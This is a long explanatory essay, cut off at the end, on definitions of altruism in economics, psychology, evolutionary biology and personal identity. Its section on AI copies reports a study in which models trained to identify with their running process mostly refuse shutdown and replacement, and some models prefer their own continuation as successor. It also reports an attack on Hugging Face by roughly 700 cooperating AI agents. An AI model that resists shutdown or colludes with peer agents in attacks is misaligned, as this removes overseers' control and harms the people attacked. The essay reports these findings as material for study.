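Here *x* is what the donor spends on herself, *g* is her own gift, and *G* is the total that the cause receives from everyone, including the government. A pure altruist, in Andreoni's sense, cares about *x* and *G*, so it makes no difference to her who provides the money. Someone who gives only for the warm glow cares about *x* and *g*. An impure altruist cares about all three, so she values her gift both for what it adds to the total and because it is hers. Andreoni's pure altruist can still want things for herself, unlike someone who performs a purely altruistic act in Kraut's sense.

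The types respond differently when the government taxes donors and gives the money to the cause they support. Suppose a charity's only donor has 100 pounds, and the government takes 10 pounds from her for the charity. The table uses simple utility functions, chosen so that each type gives 50 pounds before the tax.

| Type of donor | Utility function | Gift after the tax | Charity's total |
|---|---|---|---|
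| Pure altruist | ln *x* + ln *G* | 40 | 50 |
| Impure altruist | ln *x* + ½ ln *G* + ½ ln *g* | About 43 | About 53 |
| Warm glow only | ln *x* + ln *g* | 45 | 55 |

The pure altruist already had the combination of spending and charity that she wanted, so she restores it by giving 10 pounds less. Economists call this complete crowding out, because the public money replaces private gifts pound for pound. The donor who wants only the warm glow gets none from paying tax, and gives 5 pounds less only because she is poorer. The impure altruist is between them, so Andreoni's model predicts incomplete crowding out, which he found in a laboratory test in 1993.

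Incomplete crowding out is evidence against pure altruism as Andreoni defines it, but it does not show that donors give to get a pleasant feeling. They may not notice where their taxes go, or they may think they have a duty to give that paying tax does not fulfil. In the model, *g* represents only the fact that a donor's own gift matters to her, which Sen's commitment could explain just as well as warm glow.

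### Reasons for and against requiring a cost

The best reason to require a cost is that it makes sincerity easier to judge. Pfattheicher and colleagues point out that requiring a cost excludes much the same self-interested help as a requirement about ultimate desires, but in a very different way. A loss of money is easier to observe than an ultimate desire. Johnson (2019), in *Moral Reputation and the Psychology of Giving*, adds that donors control how much they give, whereas the resulting good also depends on the charity and on luck.

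Cost also seems to affect how much credit a helper deserves. If a pensioner and a millionaire each give 50 pounds to the same charity, the gifts do equal good, but many people would admire the pensioner more.

Neither argument shows that altruism must be costly. A cost can be good evidence of concern without being part of what concern is, just as a limp is evidence of pain although people can be in pain without limping. The evidence can also mislead, since people sometimes spend a lot on others to become famous. The argument about credit concerns how admirable an altruistic act is, not whether it is altruistic.

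A cost condition can also penalise people for helping well. Suppose two volunteers deliver meals to the same number of people, but one finishes in an hour because she planned her route, while the other takes three. If we rank them by cost, the second is more altruistic, and the first could catch up by taking a needlessly long route.

Requiring altruism to cost the helper something can also exclude people who enjoy helping. Schefczyk and Peacock follow Aristotle in thinking that pleasure in benefiting others is the sign of a true altruist, and their way of counting costs allows a donor who enjoys giving to qualify. But a retired teacher who tutors a neighbour's child for free, and would otherwise have spent the afternoon watching television she does not much like, gives up nothing she values. Her help therefore fails the condition, however much she cares about the child.

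Schefczyk and Peacock keep an expected cost as a condition of altruism, but cost seems more useful as a measure of how altruistic someone is. Their own idea of degrees suggests this use, because it depends on the net cost a helper is *willing* to bear. The efficient volunteer might have been willing to drive for three hours if the meals had required it, and the teacher might have gone on tutoring even if it had meant missing a holiday. Willingness to bear a cost reflects the strength of someone's concern, whereas the actual cost depends partly on skill and circumstances.

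### How people judge sacrifice

Johnson tested whether people praise donors for what they give up or for the good they do. In his first study, 533 Americans read about donations to charity. In one version, a donor named Julia gave $20, $200 or $2,000, and her gift cured either one child or ten of blindness. The participants rated how praiseworthy the donation was, from 0 to 10.

Each tenfold increase in the donation raised praise by an average of 0.40 points. Helping ten times as many people raised it by only 0.16 points (twice the regression coefficient of 0.08, because of how Johnson coded the conditions), which was not statistically significant. Johnson concluded that people took no account of the good done, but his data do not quite show this, since the 95% confidence interval for the effect of helping ten times as many people extends to 0.44 points, more than the average effect of a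 tenfold increase in the donation.

Johnson's explanation is that people treat a large donation as a sign of good character. If so, the size of a donation should matter less when people already know the donor is generous. In a second study, 509 people read about donors who gave away about 30% of their salaries every year. The effect of giving ten times as much money on praise fell to 0.25 points, and donation size no longer significantly affected ratings of character. Helping ten times as many people now raised praise by 0.28 points, about the same as the effect of giving more. Johnson had not predicted this last result and advises caution about it.

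When people gave time instead of money, however, the good done predicted praise and the amount of time given did not. An earlier paper, *Dimensions of Altruism* (Johnson, 2018), also reports that people considered effectiveness when they directly compared an ineffective act that took a large sacrifice with an effective act that took a small one. The preference for sacrifice may therefore come partly from judging donations one at a time, without knowing what the money could have achieved.

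These studies concern merit more than the definition of altruism, because Johnson asked whether donations were praiseworthy, not whether they were altruistic. The size of a donation is also only a rough measure of sacrifice. The first study gave no information about income, and giving $2,000 might be a much greater sacrifice for one donor than for another.

### Personal gain and unearned credit

If people value sacrifice, they may also object when a helper profits. Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, described a man who volunteers many hours a week where a woman works, only because he wants to go out with her. One group read that she worked at a homeless shelter, where his volunteering also helped the homeless, and rated his morality 4.75 out of 9 on average. Another group read that she worked at a coffee shop and rated it 5.62. A third group read both stories and rated him about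 equally in each, which suggests that the difference disappears when people compare the two cases directly.

In another experiment, people imagined choosing between two fundraising firms, one of which would raise more money but keep more for itself. Those who imagined running a charity gave up an average of $173,470 in funds to avoid the more profitable firm, compared with $59,090 for those who imagined running a corporation. The difference was statistically significant, but the amounts are imprecise because there were only 93 participants.

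Newman and Cain think that people compare a self-interested helper with someone who would have helped selflessly, but don't make this comparison when someone is merely selfish. They tested this with a businessman who wanted to attract customers. Participants rated him lower when he gave millions to charity for this purpose (5.70) than when he spent the money on advertising (6.34). When participants were reminded that he could have spent the money the other way, they rated him higher for giving to charity (6.53) than for advertising (5.49).

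Hafenbrädl (2026), in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, proposes that people reserve praise, trust and status for costly help, and regard anyone who seeks these rewards without bearing the cost as a cheat. If he is right, people can give lower ratings to a helper who benefits without believing that real altruism must leave the helper worse off. He repeated the volunteering experiment with 798 people and again found lower ratings for the man at the shelter, 4.63 against 5.33. But when the man told the woman at the start why he wanted to volunteer, the ratings were almost identical, at 5.07 and 5.09.

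A further experiment with 1,195 people kept the profit constant. The owner of a drug company expected to make $7 million from a new drug, and in some versions she also planned to give it free to poor people in developing countries. People rated her morality at 7.45 when she had no charitable plan, 7.99 when she told investors about both the free drugs and the profit, and 6.32 when she told them only about the free drugs. They did not object to her making money from a project that helped others, provided that she was open about it.

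Hafenbrädl also compared different kinds of reward in an experiment with 401 people. Participants gave lower moral ratings to someone who helped to gain praise, liking, trust or status than to someone who did something neutral, such as going for a hike. They rated someone who helped for the "warm glow", because it would make him feel very good, higher than the hiker but lower than someone who wanted to help people in need.

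## Cost and benefit in evolutionary biology

Evolutionary biologists also say that altruism must cost the helper something, but they measure both the cost and the recipient's benefit in reproductive fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines this as expected number of offspring. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call helps its companions escape a predator but makes itself more likely to be attacked. Sterile worker ants and most worker honeybees are an extreme case because they have no offspring.

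### Why neither kind of altruism implies the other

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes Sober and Wilson's argument in *Unto Others* that neither biological nor psychological altruism implies the other. An organism can lower its own fitness and raise another's without having a mind, so biological altruism does not imply a desire for anyone's good. Natural selection may well have given humans and some other animals an ultimate desire for their offspring to do well. A mother with this desire is a psychological altruist, but usually not a biological one, because helping her offspring normally increases her own fitness.

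Suppose a bird exhausts herself feeding her chicks. As a result, three more of them survive, but she raises one fewer chick the following year. She has made a sacrifice in the ordinary sense, yet she ends up with two more offspring than if she had spared herself.

Evolution need not rule out sincere concern for others, as the case of parents shows. When the biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed", he may have meant that it does.

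Part of the confusion comes from mixing proximate and ultimate explanations, which *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner 2007) illustrates with black-headed gulls that remove broken eggshells from their nests. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism. Gulls tend to remove objects that are egg-coloured, frilly-edged and very light. An ultimate explanation describes the effect on fitness, which here is that predators are less likely to find the brood. "Ultimate" means something different here than in "ultimate desire". A mother's love is part of the proximate explanation of her care, even if she wants her child's good for its own sake.

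Evolution may still provide evidence about motives. Clavien and Chapuisat think that natural selection probably favoured caring emotions because they are an effective way to make intelligent social animals help each other. Sober and Wilson also argued that evolution gives us reason to think psychological altruism exists. According to *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, Stephen Stich found three of their four arguments unconvincing and thought that the fourth left room for egoistic explanations. For example, a parent might reliably protect her child because she cannot bear the anxiety she feels when the child is in danger.

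### Four kinds of social behaviour

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton classified social behaviour by its effects on the fitness of the actor and the recipient. He named two of the four combinations of effects altruism and selfishness, and later named a third spite. West and colleagues proposed "mutual benefit" for the fourth.

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit: a bird helps to raise another pair's young, and the larger group makes the helper safer too | Selfishness: an animal steals another's food |
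| **Actor loses** | Altruism: a sterile ant rears the queen's young | Spite: an animal harms a rival and has fewer offspring as a result |

Many biologists use "cooperation" for altruistic help as well as mutual benefit, so West and colleagues did not want to use it as the name for mutual benefit. They reserved it for behaviour that natural selection favours at least partly because it benefits the recipient. Dung beetles feed on elephant dung, but elephants do not produce dung because it benefits beetles, so this is not cooperation. The condition resembles the requirement that a human helper intend the benefit, but it concerns a behaviour's evolutionary history rather than anyone's intentions.

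Biologists classify an act by whether it raises or lowers the actor's own number of surviving offspring over its whole life, not by whether the actor does better or worse than its neighbours. Counting effects over the whole life settles when to stop counting later returns, a question that economists leave open.

### Hamilton's rule

It is not obvious how altruism could evolve. A monkey that never gives alarm calls still benefits from the calls of others, without the risk of calling. Silent monkeys should therefore leave more offspring, and calling should disappear.

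Hamilton's answer was that relatives share genes. We can see how this works by following a rare gene that makes animals help a relative:

1. The helper has *c* fewer offspring. Each would have had a one-in-two chance of inheriting the gene, so the helper passes on ½*c* fewer copies.
2. The recipient has *b* more offspring. It carries the same gene, inherited from a shared ancestor, with probability *r*, which biologists call relatedness. On average it therefore passes on *r* × ½*b* more copies.
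3. The gene becomes more common if the gain is greater than the loss, so that ½*rb* > ½*c*. Multiplying both sides by two gives Hamilton's rule:

*rb* > *c*

Full siblings have a relatedness of ½, because the parent who gave the helper a particular copy of a gene had a one-in-two chance of giving the same copy to the sibling. Half-siblings share only one parent, which halves their relatedness to ¼. The table shows what happens when helping leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more.

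| Recipient | *r* | *rb* compared with *c* | Does natural selection favour helping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | ½ | 1.5 > 1 | Yes |
| Half-sibling | ¼ | 0.75 < 1 | No |
| Full cousin | ⅛ | 0.375 < 1 | No |

Helping is biologically altruistic in all three cases because the helper loses one offspring and the recipient gains three. Hamilton's rule concerns whether such help will spread, not whether it is altruistic.

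Biologists measure the cost of helping by the helper's own offspring alone. If an animal helps a full sibling and its own reproduction falls by 1, the help is costly even if the animal's *inclusive fitness*, which also counts its effects on relatives in proportion to their relatedness, rises by 0.5. If biologists measured cost by inclusive fitness, no behaviour that natural selection favoured could be altruistic. Economists face the same difficulty if they measure cost by preference. By the biologists' measure, Dawkins's phrase "the selfish gene" does not imply that animals are selfish, although Clavien and Chapuisat find that scholars outside biology often read it that way.

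A central prediction of the theory is that costly help goes more often to relatives. Birch and Okasha (2015) report that researchers have amply confirmed this in microbes, insects and vertebrates. But relatedness does not explain all helping. Taborsky, Frommen and Riehl (2016) note in *Correlated pay-offs are key to cooperation* that some cooperatively breeding groups of insects and vertebrates consist mainly of non-relatives.

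Kinship matters because it makes altruists more likely to help other altruists. The encyclopedia shows this with a game in which organisms interact in pairs. Two altruists get 11 units of fitness each, and two selfish organisms get 5 each. When an altruist meets a selfish partner, the altruist gets nothing and the partner gets 20. In a population that is half altruists, if pairs form at random, altruists average 5.5 and selfish organisms 12.5, so altruism declines. But if four out of five organisms of each type have a partner of their own type, altruists average 8.8 and selfish organisms 8, so altruism spreads. Anything that brings altruists together, such as a shared preference for a feeding ground, could have this effect, but kinship is the most important cause in practice.

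### Why reciprocal altruism is not altruism

Vampire bats that have fed well regurgitate blood for group members that have not. The encyclopedia lists this as an example of altruism, but Clavien and Chapuisat call it cooperative food sharing, because the bats that receive blood give blood in return after a successful hunt.

In 1971 Robert Trivers argued that help between unrelated animals can evolve if they take turns, and he called this reciprocal altruism. Suppose that giving blood costs a bat 1 unit of fitness, that receiving blood when it is starving is worth 3, and that the chance of repayment is *p*. Over its lifetime, the bat's expected net cost is

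*c* = 1 − 3*p*.

If the chance of repayment is 80%, *c* is −1.4, so the bat gains by sharing. Sharing is altruistic only if the chance of repayment is below one in three. Sharing usually benefits both bats over a lifetime, even if it looks altruistic on the first night.

West and colleagues therefore prefer the terms "reciprocity" and "reciprocal cooperation", though they do not expect "reciprocal altruism" to disappear. They suspect that this last name has encouraged people to treat kin selection and reciprocity as the two main explanations of altruism, although reciprocity explains help that is not altruistic in Hamilton's sense. They add that this doesn't make such help less interesting or easier to explain.

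Reciprocity does not rule out psychological altruism. A woman may nurse a sick friend purely out of affection, and the friend may later save her life. Her motive is altruistic even if her help turns out to increase her own fitness.

The lifetime rule also affects how we interpret laboratory games such as Fehr and Gächter's. West and colleagues suggest that players punish free riders they will never meet again because punishing usually benefited the punisher during human evolution, and that the tendency persists in artificial situations where it brings no benefit. If so, a single punishment can be costly even though the tendency to punish evolved because it was usually beneficial.

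### Who shares the benefit

Biologists do not all accept Hamilton's way of counting costs and benefits. In *What is altruism?*, Kerr, Godfrey-Smith and Feldman (2004) trace disagreements about the evolution of altruism to biologists' different interpretations of the concept, both on who receives the benefit and on how to assess the cost.

Suppose four animals share a nest, and one builds a wall against floods. The builder loses 2 units of fitness by building the wall, and the wall produces 12. If it protects all four equally, each gains 3, so the builder has a net gain of 3 − 2 = 1. Biologists call this a whole-group benefit. If the animal instead loses 2 units by gathering food for the other three, who gain 4 each, it has a net loss of 2. This is an others-only benefit.

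| | Whole-group benefit | Others-only benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Net effect on the actor | +1 | −2 |
| Net effect on each other member | +3 | +4 |
| Verdict if we compare the actor with how it would have done without helping | Mutual benefit | Altruism |
| Verdict if we compare the actor with the other members | Weak altruism: the actor is 2 behind | Weak altruism: the actor is 6 behind |

The term "weak altruism" comes from David Sloan Wilson and other biologists who study selection between groups. It means behaviour that leaves the actor worse off than the other members of its group, even if the actor gains. Clavien and Chapuisat note that Wilson and Hamilton published very similar models in 1975, but Wilson called the behaviour in them altruistic and Hamilton did not. This apparent contradiction arises because they defined altruism differently.

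The comparison within the group is important because it shows that the wall-builder does all the work and gains the least, so its neighbours have a reason to let it build. But West and colleagues object that a gene spreads when its bearers do better than the whole breeding population, not just their neighbours. If groups form at random, an animal gains 1 by building a wall whatever its neighbours do, so building will spread. An animal that gathers food for the others always loses 2, so gathering will decline unless the group members are closely enough related. By Hamilton's rule, gathering spreads if 12*r* > 2, which is true among half-siblings but not among cousins. Comparing how the actor does with how it would otherwise have done is therefore the better way to identify behaviour that needs a special explanation.

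Biologists must also decide whether the benefit must go to other individuals or to the group as a whole. In both versions of the example the group gains 10 in total, so the choice makes no difference. But if the actor lost 2 and the others gained only 1.5 between them, the group would lose 0.5. The act would be altruistic if a benefit to others is enough, but not if the group as a whole must gain.

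These disagreements are mostly about words: biologists can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether building the wall is altruistic. In *Master Class*, Wilson describes theories of kin selection and group selection as different perspectives on the same causal processes, and West and colleagues also consider the two mathematically identical.

### What a measure of fitness leaves out

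Philosophers can learn from how explicit biologists are about cost. Someone who says that a volunteer gains nothing from her work should specify over what period, compared with what, and whether she shares in the benefit. If she helps to build a flood barrier that protects her own house, she may end up worse off than neighbours who stayed at home but better off than if nobody had built it. We can then ask separately whether she helped for her neighbours' sake.

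However, fitness is a poor measure of a person's well-being. A couple who want no children may be glad of free contraception, although it lowers their expected number of offspring. We therefore can't infer from biological altruism whether help made anyone's life better or why anyone helped.

Hamilton's table also includes only two parties. *How to distinguish altruism from spite* (2013) discusses populations in which total fitness cannot grow, so some individuals can gain only if others lose. Suppose a helper in such a population loses 1 unit of fitness and the recipient gains 3. Outsiders must then lose 2 between them, even if the helper is not hostile to them, but the act is still altruistic towards the recipient.

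In *What, If Anything, is Biological Altruism?*, Halperin and Levy raise a more basic problem. Fitness effects alone don't distinguish altruism from selfishness, because in both, one party gains fitness and the other loses it. We also need to know which party is the actor. If a deer falls into a pit and a wolf eats it, the deer loses fitness and the wolf gains it, but nobody calls the deer an altruist.

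Accidents like this are fairly easy to exclude, for instance by requiring that natural selection maintain the behaviour because it benefits others. Halperin and Levy think parasites are harder to exclude. The drumming katydid, a kind of cricket, normally avoids ponds, but when parasitic hairworms infect it, it jumps into the water and drowns, and the worms emerge to breed. Katydids may have evolved no defence because one would reduce their fitness overall. Halperin and Levy conclude that selection has maintained the katydid's behaviour, so the definition wrongly counts it as altruistic. This seems too quick, because if katydids remain vulnerable for that reason, the benefit to the worms is not why selection has maintained the behaviour.

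Worker ants are harder to classify. In some species, chemicals released by the queen or by other workers keep a worker sterile, and in others her nest-mates eat the eggs she lays. We could say that she gives up reproduction for the queen's sake, or that the queen and the other workers exploit her. Halperin and Levy doubt that there is a principled way to choose between these descriptions, because both sides influence the outcome and have evolved together. When a woman's money ends up with a charity, we usually know whether she gave it or someone took it from her. Biologists who call a worker ant an altruist rely on a similar distinction, which they cannot draw from their measurements of fitness.

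## Who counts as another

Every definition of altruism assumes that the helper and the recipient are different individuals. Some philosophers doubt that this line is as sharp or as important as people think. Even where the line is clear, we have to say which beings a helper can benefit for their own sake.

### Saving for old age

Suppose a man of 20 gives up pleasures worth £1,000 to him so that he can have comforts worth £3,000 at 70. If the old man is the same person, the later return counts towards the saver's net cost, which is £1,000 − £3,000 = −£2,000, so he has made a good investment. If the old man is somebody else, the saver's net cost is £1,000 and the recipient's benefit is £3,000, so paying into a pension is behaviourally altruistic.

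In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave reasons to take the second description seriously. He argued that what matters in survival is psychological links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, rather than identity itself. These links come in degrees and usually weaken over the years. A man at 20 may have less in common with himself at 70 than with a close friend his own age. Parfit described a boy who starts to smoke, knowing but hardly caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later. The boy regards his older self much as he might regard another person. Parfit thought we should criticise great imprudence on moral grounds, as we criticise harm to others.

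On this view, the difference between egoism and altruism is a matter of degree. It also seems to threaten psychological egoism, because if the old man is in effect someone else, the millions of people who save for old age every month are making sacrifices for another's good. An egoist can reply that they save only because they expect to *be* the old person. May's definition supports this reply because it depends on whose benefit the saver has in mind. So Parfit could be right about personal identity even if ordinary savers are not altruists.

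Thomas Nagel used the same comparison for a different purpose. As Kraut explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel thought it irrational to discount a pain merely because it is in the future, and equally irrational to discount one merely because someone else will feel it. Parfit's argument could lead people to care less about their own distant future, whereas Nagel thought they should extend to others the concern they already have for that future. His argument does not require them to doubt that other people are distinct from themselves.

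### Doubts about the self

David Hume looked for his self by introspection and found only particular perceptions, such as heat, love or pain. Buddhist philosophers had reached a similar conclusion long before. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, the monk Nagasena compares a person to a chariot, which is nothing more than its wheels, axle and other parts.

The eighth-century Buddhist Shantideva argued that suffering has no owner, so we should prevent it simply because it is suffering. He imagined an objector who says that each sufferer should deal with his own pain. Shantideva answered that the hand protects the foot, even though the foot's pain does not belong to the hand.

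If there are no selves, an egoist has nobody to favour and an altruist has nobody else to help, so the contrast between them disappears. It does not follow that we should prevent all suffering, because someone who cared about pain only when it was her own might conclude that she had no reason to care about any pain. To reach that conclusion about preventing suffering, Shantideva needs the further premise that suffering is bad whoever feels it, which people who believe in selves can also accept.

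The British philosopher T. H. Green started instead from society. Kraut cites his *Prolegomena to Ethics* (1883) and David Brink's 2003 study of him in connection with the view that human beings are by nature parts of a larger social whole, as fingers and arms are parts of a body. On this view, just as we do not call a hand generous for feeding the mouth, we should stop sorting motives into self-interested and altruistic ones and ask how people contribute to their community.

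Kraut does not try to refute these views. He sets them aside in favour of three common-sense assumptions:

- A human being persists from birth to death, however much her mind changes.
- The word "I" refers to someone, even though introspection reveals no object called the self.
- No human being is by nature part of a whole in the way that an arm is.

"What is good for me?" and "What is good for her?" are therefore different questions, which seems reasonable. Someone who saves for a pension can expect to enjoy it, but not the comforts he buys for a stranger. A woman may also leave her community and live well, whereas an arm cut from a body cannot. In any case, research on motives can proceed without solving the problem of personal identity, as long as helpers distinguish their own good from other people's.

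### Whether empathy merges self and other

Some psychologists think helpers do not always see themselves as separate from the person they help. In 1997, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues argued in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* that the conditions that lead to empathy also make people feel they overlap with the person in need. If so, people who seem to help selflessly are partly helping themselves.

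Participants rated how willing they would be to help someone in need, who could be anyone from a near-stranger to a close relative. Two questions measured their feeling of "oneness" with that person. For the first, they chose which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best represented the relationship. For the second, they rated on a seven-point scale how far they would use the word "we" for themselves and the other person.

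In all three studies, people who felt more empathy were more willing to help, but *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* reports that this effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for how much people felt at one with the person in need. Cialdini and his colleagues concluded that empathy is mainly an emotional signal of this oneness.

Batson and five colleagues replied the same year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they identified several problems with the method and ran two experiments that avoided them, in which empathy clearly did contribute to helping. They used the circles and two other measures. For one, participants rated how similar they were to the person in need. For the other, they rated themselves and that person on a list of traits, and the researchers averaged the differences. If a participant rates herself 7, 4 and 6 on three traits and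 the other person 6, 4 and 8, the average difference is (1 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 1.

Cialdini's group replied in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping* that Batson had not measured the rival motives adequately, and that empathy by itself leads at best to superficial help. A later study, *The Effects of Perspective Taking on Motivations for Helping*, again found that the link between empathy and helping disappeared after the researchers controlled for oneness and negative feelings.

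Even if Cialdini's group is right about the statistics, it is doubtful that oneness makes help selfish. Two things are *qualitatively* identical if they are exactly alike, and *numerically* identical if they are the same thing. Sophia at 30 and Sophia at 70 are very different, but they are numerically the same person, which is why the encyclopedia counts her pension as self-interested. To show that helpers are helping themselves, psychologists would have to show that helpers believe they are numerically identical with the recipient. None of the four measures shows this. Similar trait ratings show only that a helper thinks the other person is like her, and a husband who says "we" still knows which of them has the broken leg. May adds that anyone who truly believed he existed in two separate bodies would be deluded.

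*Empathy, Altruism and Group Identification* offers a more plausible interpretation, in which merging means identifying with a group that both people belong to. Helping for this reason need not be selfish either. If the helper ultimately wants the group to do well, her motive is what Batson calls collectivism, which the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) distinguishes from both egoism and altruism. If she wants her fellow member to do well for his own sake, and their shared membership only explains why she noticed him, she is an altruist. Kraut says the same of a man who helps someone who was kind to him in childhood. Their shared past explains whom he helps, but he can still be acting for that person's sake.

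### AI agents that run as copies

May's point about delusion does not easily apply to language models. A developer can run the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, as thousands of separate processes. If one of these processes helps another, whether it has helped another individual depends on what counts as an individual.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people who talk to a language model are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. A forum post, *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors*, compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which a customer can rely on even though no single machine has to hold it. According to the same post, the philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects the idea that a conversation passed from machine to machine forms one lasting individual,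 and links it to Parfit's account of personal identity.

If Chalmers is right, two copies of a model in separate conversations are two individuals, and one can help the other. But if the individual is the set of weights, a copy that gives up computing time to another copy is only moving resources within the same individual.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, studied what happens when a model learns one of these answers. They trained five versions of each of five open-weight models, each version on a different idea of what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the running process, its family of related models, its goal or its preferences. The training texts stated what the model was and when it would cease to exist, but included no preferences, intentions or value judgements. They then asked whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the model itself,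 and whether the model would approve of being shut down and replaced. The percentages are averages over the five models.

| What "I" refers to | Says that an identical copy is itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
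| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The 39% figure understates how much the family-trained models identified with the copy, because when they answered no, they usually explained that both copies were parts of one larger self.

Whether a model sacrifices itself by accepting replacement by a copy therefore depends on what it counts as itself. A model trained to identify with its weights loses nothing it counts as itself when it accepts. A model trained to identify with its running process would be sacrificing itself, and it usually refuses. Someone who saw only the choices might mistake the first model for the more altruistic one.

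A similar mistake is possible when a model designs its successor. Hao and Ho asked models to choose between a successor that was the model's own continuation, one subordinate to the model and one that followed the human operator. Without special training, the models chose the successor that followed the operator 96% of the time. After training to identify with a goal, they chose it 46% of the time and their own continuation 44% of the time. Care for a successor could therefore be a form of self-preservation.

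The models answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The results show that training can change what a model treats as itself, but they don't show what deployed agents believe they are.

That uncertainty affects how we interpret the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by roughly 700 AI agents. According to Cassel and colleagues, METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that agents joined from "a general inclination to help their peers". Some risked their own scores to test techniques that would be useful to the others. This looks like altruism, but Cassel and colleagues conjecture that the agents may have treated the whole swarm as their identity, in which case they were helping a larger self. Other commentators suggest that training with many agents had rewarded such behaviour, or that the agents were following a strategy that it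 was rational to commit to in advance.

Researchers could test the conjecture by placing an outsider in the same need as a member of the swarm. An agent that cares about others for their own sake should help both, while one that is looking after a larger self should help only the member. The test would also need to rule out ordinary group loyalty, for instance by asking agents whether they would accept replacement by another member, as Hao and Ho did.

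Copies that work on different tasks receive different information, and one can fail where another succeeds. In this respect they resemble identical twins, who are alike but are still two people. If a process or a conversation can have welfare of its own, then helping a copy benefits another, whatever the helper believes. But if the helper helps only because it believes the copy is itself, its motive is not altruistic.

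### Grounds of moral standing

A recipient of altruism must be distinct from the helper and have a life or existence that can go better or worse for it. A student devoted to *Ulysses* is not an altruist, because although the novel is distinct from the student, nothing can be good or bad for a book.

A being has moral standing if its interests count for its own sake. Philosophers have proposed several grounds for this status:

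- *Sentience* is the capacity to have good or bad experiences. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, and not whether they can reason or talk.
- *Interests* may extend further than feelings. Some philosophers hold that even a tree has a good of its own, because it can flourish or wither. Others count only beings with desires.
- *Agency*, in Immanuel Kant's demanding sense, is the capacity to act on reasons. Kant thought that we should avoid cruelty to animals mainly because it makes us harsher towards people.
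- *Species membership* gives standing to all human beings because they are human.
- *Relationship* bases standing on ties such as those between parent and child or between owner and dog.

The table applies these grounds to cases where people disagree.

| Ground | Animals | Future people | The dead | Groups | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Yes, if they can feel | Yes, once they exist | Only while they lived | Only the members | Only if they have experiences |
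| Interests | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, if their wishes still count | Disputed | Perhaps, if they have preferences |
| Agency | Few or none, in Kant's sense | Most of them | Only while they lived | Perhaps, if they decide collectively | Perhaps |
| Being human | No | Yes | Yes | Only the members | No |
| Relationship | Pets more than wild animals | Weak for distant generations | Yes, for those who knew them | Yes, for members | Only where there are ties |

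Agency in Kant's sense seems to exclude infants, who cannot yet act on reasons, though almost everyone thinks we can help them for their own sake. Species membership includes infants but would exclude an intelligent visitor from another planet who was in pain. A relationship can give someone special duties, but an orphan whom nobody loves surely has standing too. Sentience is the best criterion for all three cases. It may not be the only ground for standing, but it is hard to see why a being's suffering should count for nothing because the being cannot reason, belongs to another species or is unloved.

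#### Animals and future people

A person who feeds a stray cat because it is hungry can be fully altruistic, since the cat can be better or worse off and she can care about that for its own sake. She doesn't need to know the cat or expect anything from it.

Future people will have feelings, but they are harder to help than they seem. Parfit imagined someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. A walker who picks up the glass benefits whichever child would have stepped on it. But a choice such as a country's energy policy also affects who will be born, because it changes who has children together and when. After two centuries, the population may consist of entirely different people. If the country uses up its resources, the people who then live in poverty cannot say that the other policy would have been better for them, because they would never have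 existed under it.

Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It makes a definition of altruism based on actual benefit hard to apply, because a policy of saving resources may make no particular person better off than she would otherwise have been. The motive account has less trouble, because a voter can want whoever lives in two hundred years to live well without having any individual in mind.

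#### The dead

Suppose a woman publishes her late friend's poems because he had hoped that people would read them. If only experiences can be good or bad for someone, she cannot benefit him, since he will never know. If it is good for people to have their desires fulfilled, she may have benefited him, though it is hard to say when. One answer is that publication makes it true that his hopes while alive were not in vain.

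On the motive account, she can be an altruist whether or not the dead can benefit, as long as she acts for his sake. If they cannot, she is like the man who searches a burning house for a child who has already escaped. But if she publishes the poems because they deserve readers, her motive is closer to that of the student of *Ulysses*.

#### Groups

Helping a choir or a nation usually means helping its members, but preserving a group does not always help them. Suppose that all the members of a village choir would be happier if they joined the choir in the next town, but a donor pays to keep the old choir going because she cannot bear to see it end. Unless the choir has interests of its own, she is preserving something she values without benefiting anyone. The case for such interests may be stronger for a group that makes collective decisions, but even that group does not suffer when it dissolves.

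#### AI systems

Cassel and colleagues describe two possible grounds for the standing of AI systems, sentience and robust agency. Researchers disagree about sentience. Some think that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism, or that language models lack the brain features associated with it. Others see no obvious technical barrier to building conscious systems.

The second ground depends on what welfare is. If welfare consists only of experiences, a system without consciousness has no welfare, however skilfully it pursues its goals. If welfare consists of satisfied preferences, such a system might have it, and someone could help the system by giving it what it prefers. When one model shares resources with another, Cassel and colleagues cannot tell from its behaviour whether it is trying to improve the other's experiences or satisfy the other's preferences, since sharing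 could do either.

Even if some AI systems have welfare, we must decide how many recipients there are. A thousand running copies of a model could be one individual if the individual is the set of weights, or a thousand if each conversation involves a separate one. A helper who wants to do the most good needs to know this before she can compare helping the copies with helping a thousand people.

### The expanding circle

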